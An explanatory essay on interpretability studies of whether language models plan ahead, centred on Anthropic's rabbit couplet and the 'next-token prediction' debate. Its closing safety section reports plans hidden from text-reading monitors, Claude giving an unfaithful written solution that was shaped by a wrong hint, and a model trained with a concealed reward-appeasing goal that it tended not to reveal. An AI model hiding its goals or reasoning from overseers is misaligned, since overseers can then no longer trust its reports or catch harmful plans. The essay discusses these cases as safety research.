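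This test could have missed a plan because Jacopin searched for features that promote particular words, which favours features that make the model write a word immediately. The newline features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to represent a word without making the model write it immediately. Jacopin therefore added a patching test that doesn't need features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the newline's activations in one poem with those from the other at every layer.

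With patching, the fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the test was large enough to detect a success rate of 1.4%. The test covered only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems. The newline activations in each pair differed, so they held some information about how the third line ended, but as in most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, that information did not control the rhyme.

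*Planning or Improvisation?* presents its negative result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of Anthropic's result. Model size may be one reason for the difference. Jacopin describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the study, but this is an estimate because Anthropic has not published its size. The negative result does not contradict Maar and colleagues, who could steer small models at the last word of the first line.

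### Whether remembering a rhyme counts as planning

Most of the positive results from open models therefore concern that last word. Both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen treat a change of rhyme after steering there as evidence of forward planning, which seems too generous. A model that has just read "fright" can represent how the word sounds whether or not a second line follows. Altering that representation is much like altering the word itself, so the rhyme would also change in a model that improvised. Such a model would write most of the second line and only then use the altered sound to choose a rhyming word.

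The Qwen-3 circuit works roughly this way, so for most of the line it is closer to improvisation than to planning. A model that looks back shortly before the end of a line can still prepare a little. In one of the couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed, Gemma2 9B originally ended a line with "every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain", a plan of only a few words in which "sun and" leads up to the rhyme.

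The newline in the larger Gemma models is a better candidate for holding a plan for the whole line. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is due, but not on the newline after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on newlines, which fits with newline steering having failed in that model. Even in Gemma, the feature represents a sound that dozens of words share. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newline held "rabbit" and "habit" as separate candidates, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the phrase leading up to the rhyme. None of the studies of open models found a newline that both held separate candidate words and affected the phrase leading up to the rhyme in this way.

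## How the finding is used against the phrase "just next-token prediction"

Public debate about the rabbit couplet began as soon as Anthropic published it, long before anyone had looked for the same behaviour in open models. In its launch post of 27 March 2025, Anthropic called the result "powerful evidence" that models "may think on much longer horizons" even though they are trained to output one word at a time.

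That week, Perrigo opened the Time article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* with the couplet and presented it as a challenge to the belief that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". Kahn (2025) wrote more cautiously in the Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that Claude learns some longer-range planning, "at least when it comes to certain kinds of tasks".

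Other outlets left out that qualification. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* described "deliberate planning rather than simple word-by-word prediction". PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, published by early April, was subtitled "They don't just predict the next word". It quoted Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, saying "the planning thing in poems blew me away". The remark seems to come from MIT Technology Review, which PC Gamer credits for another Batson quotation. TechSpot made the milder claim that models "don't always just predict one word after another".

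The 2026 essay *The Cathedral and the Stones* still puts the couplet first in its list of evidence against the phrase "just next word prediction". It also cites Maar and colleagues as confirming that planning "isn't an artifact of scale". That claim is too strong, given the mixed results in small open models.

### Training, output and computation

The phrase can describe how developers train a model, what the model outputs at each step, or how it computes that output. People who argue about the couplet often switch between these meanings.

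The phrase accurately describes the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of human text. Anthropic's experiments examined a finished model, so they give no reason to doubt this.

The phrase also accurately describes how models produce output. University of Toronto course notes from 2026 still describe text generation as a loop that adds one predicted word at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet this way, ending with "rabbit", so PC Gamer's subtitle is false if it refers to output.

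Some people take "just next-token prediction" to mean that the model prepares nothing beyond the next word. The newline experiments contradict this claim about computation for Claude 3.5 Haiku on at least some poems. The phrase is still correct in the weaker sense that whatever the model computes can affect the text only by changing the probability of one token after another. This is true of the "rabbit" features too, and it is compatible with planning.

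Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, drew a similar distinction in the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's post. He wrote that the phrase combines a fact about architecture (the model generates one word at a time) with a fact about the loss (training maximises the probability of the text). Later training changes the loss, but the model still generates one word at a time.

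Olah thinks neither fact limits what happens inside the model. He gives the example of choosing "An" in "An astronomer", which is similar to the "an accountant" task in the Qwen-3 study. A model could memorise the right article for each question, but Olah argues that at some point a circuit for anticipating words becomes easier to learn than tens of thousands of separate cases.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, uses the name "next-token reductio" for the argument that models only predict tokens and therefore cannot really reason or plan. Gilestro replies that the same logic would prove that brains can't reason, since neurons only pass on electrical and chemical signals. This shows that the argument is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true of a particular model, and only experiments can settle whether that model plans.

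### Two rebuttals that do not use the poem

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the phrase confuses how a system was trained with what it thinks about. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, much as language models learn by predicting tokens. In both cases, prediction shapes the system, but the system's thoughts need not be about prediction. The argument doesn't depend on predictive coding, because the example of evolution makes the same point.

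Alexander illustrates what the inside of a model looks like with an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude must track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents this count as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, and it compares counts by rotating such curves. A separate feature for every possible count would use a lot of the model's capacity, while a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise.

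A line break is a token, so Claude is literally doing next-token prediction here. The study shows that the computation behind a single prediction can be elaborate, but not that the model prepares for anything later. Alexander would need evidence like the couplet to show that.

Kelsey Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, argues from how chatbots are trained that next-token prediction is something they can do, not what they are. After pretraining, companies train the model to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning to favour responses that they and their users approve of. Piper gave GPT-2, which has had only pretraining, the words "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering. Current chatbots answer such questions, and can even write deliberately improbable text on request.

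GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as Piper acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training. One reader objected that models remain next-token predictors at every stage, because later training only shifts the distribution of their predictions. That is correct as a description of how models produce output, but Piper is right that the phrase "just next-token prediction" leaves out much of their training.

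Piper's argument does not explain where planning comes from. A commenter on Anthropic's post suggested reinforcement learning, because it rewards whole responses rather than single tokens. Reinforcement learning may strengthen planning, but it can't be necessary for all preparation, because in experiments by Wu and colleagues a model learned to prepare for later outputs from ordinary next-token training alone.

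### Objections and replies

Another commenter on Anthropic's post wrote that a model cannot plan because "there is nowhere to put a plan" and it has no memory once it has output a token. But attention lets the model use activations from the newline when it produces later tokens, and steering those activations changes the line that follows.

In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport again argues from the fact that the network is fixed, writing that a deployed model "doesn't plot or plan or learn". Newport was answering a biologist who had described chatbots as running little experiments to get what they want. The weights do stay fixed, so the model learns nothing lasting from a conversation. But it computes new activations for every text, and these are enough to hold a plan for one line.

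Some readers doubted the experiment. One suggested that "rabbit" was active only because the first line mentions a carrot, and that a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme, looked like hasty autocompletion. The carrot probably did help, but Perrigo reports that the model ended the line with "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the feature for rhymes with "it", so the subject alone was not enough to produce "rabbit". The researchers chose the word "green", and if the line follows whatever word they put at the newline, we would expect it to end in "green" without rhyming.

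The result was less obvious than some people thought. They couldn't see how a model would produce good rhymes without planning, but Gemma-2-2B rhymed the same couplet with no sign of having planned it, and Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to improvise too. Defenders of the term "fancy autocomplete" can fairly reply that it never ruled out internal preparation, but then calling a model autocomplete gives no reason to think it can't plan.

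Some commenters also complained that "planning" is too human a word. One said it implied a search, ideally with backtracking, and another worried that readers would take it to mean higher-order reasoning. Researchers on this topic use the word only for forward and backward planning, and the carrot couplet shows both without any backtracking. The worry about readers was justified, though, since The Decoder wrote of "deliberate planning" when the researchers had found two candidate words active at once. Olah told Perrigo that people lack "productive language" for these questions and that they fundamentally want to ask about mechanism.

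A commenter on *The Cathedral and the Stones* objected that most of its evidence comes from Anthropic, which profits if people believe its models are sophisticated. Studies of open models have not reproduced all of the Claude result, so the evidence for a plan as specific as ending a line with "rabbit" still comes from Anthropic.

Even if the result is correct, one rhyme proves little about longer plans. "Many words ahead" here means seven, the length of the second line. The University of Toronto notes say that next-token prediction is bad at tasks that need a lot of lookahead in one shot, such as playing chess well. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but a plan the model writes down is not evidence of one that exists only in its activations.

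The couplet doesn't establish understanding either. Gilestro thinks the evidence from inside models refutes the crudest "mere statistics" accounts, but considers it fair for sceptics to reply that "predictive utility is not yet semantic understanding". A model could represent "rabbit" early because doing so improves its predictions, even if it understands nothing about rabbits.

### Why the result matters for safety

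The safety argument depends only on the narrow version of the finding. When the model planned "rabbit" at the line break, the text contained only the poem's first line, so nobody could have learned of the plan by reading it. A model could in principle plan something harmful in the same way, and a monitor that reads only its text would not detect the plan.

Lindsey and colleagues present their method partly as an auditing tool that can sometimes flag concerning "thought processes" that are not clear from a model's responses. VentureBeat also reported the hope that researchers could use it to find safety problems that conventional external testing might miss.

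A maths example from the same research is closer to the kind of behaviour that worries safety researchers. Anthropic gave Claude a hard problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, and Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it. The hinted answer determined the steps, much as "rabbit" shaped the words before it. Reading Claude's reasoning would not have been enough to discover this, because the written solution looked like an ordinary calculation.

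In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of appeasing the biases of reward models, which score responses during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found features for it in the activations. The goal was instilled by training and was not a plan for a particular sentence, so the experiment supports inspecting activations more than it supports any claim about planning.

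These methods are still far from dependable enough for monitoring models. In March 2025, understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The methods can also miss plans, so an auditor who finds no plan cannot conclude that the model has none.
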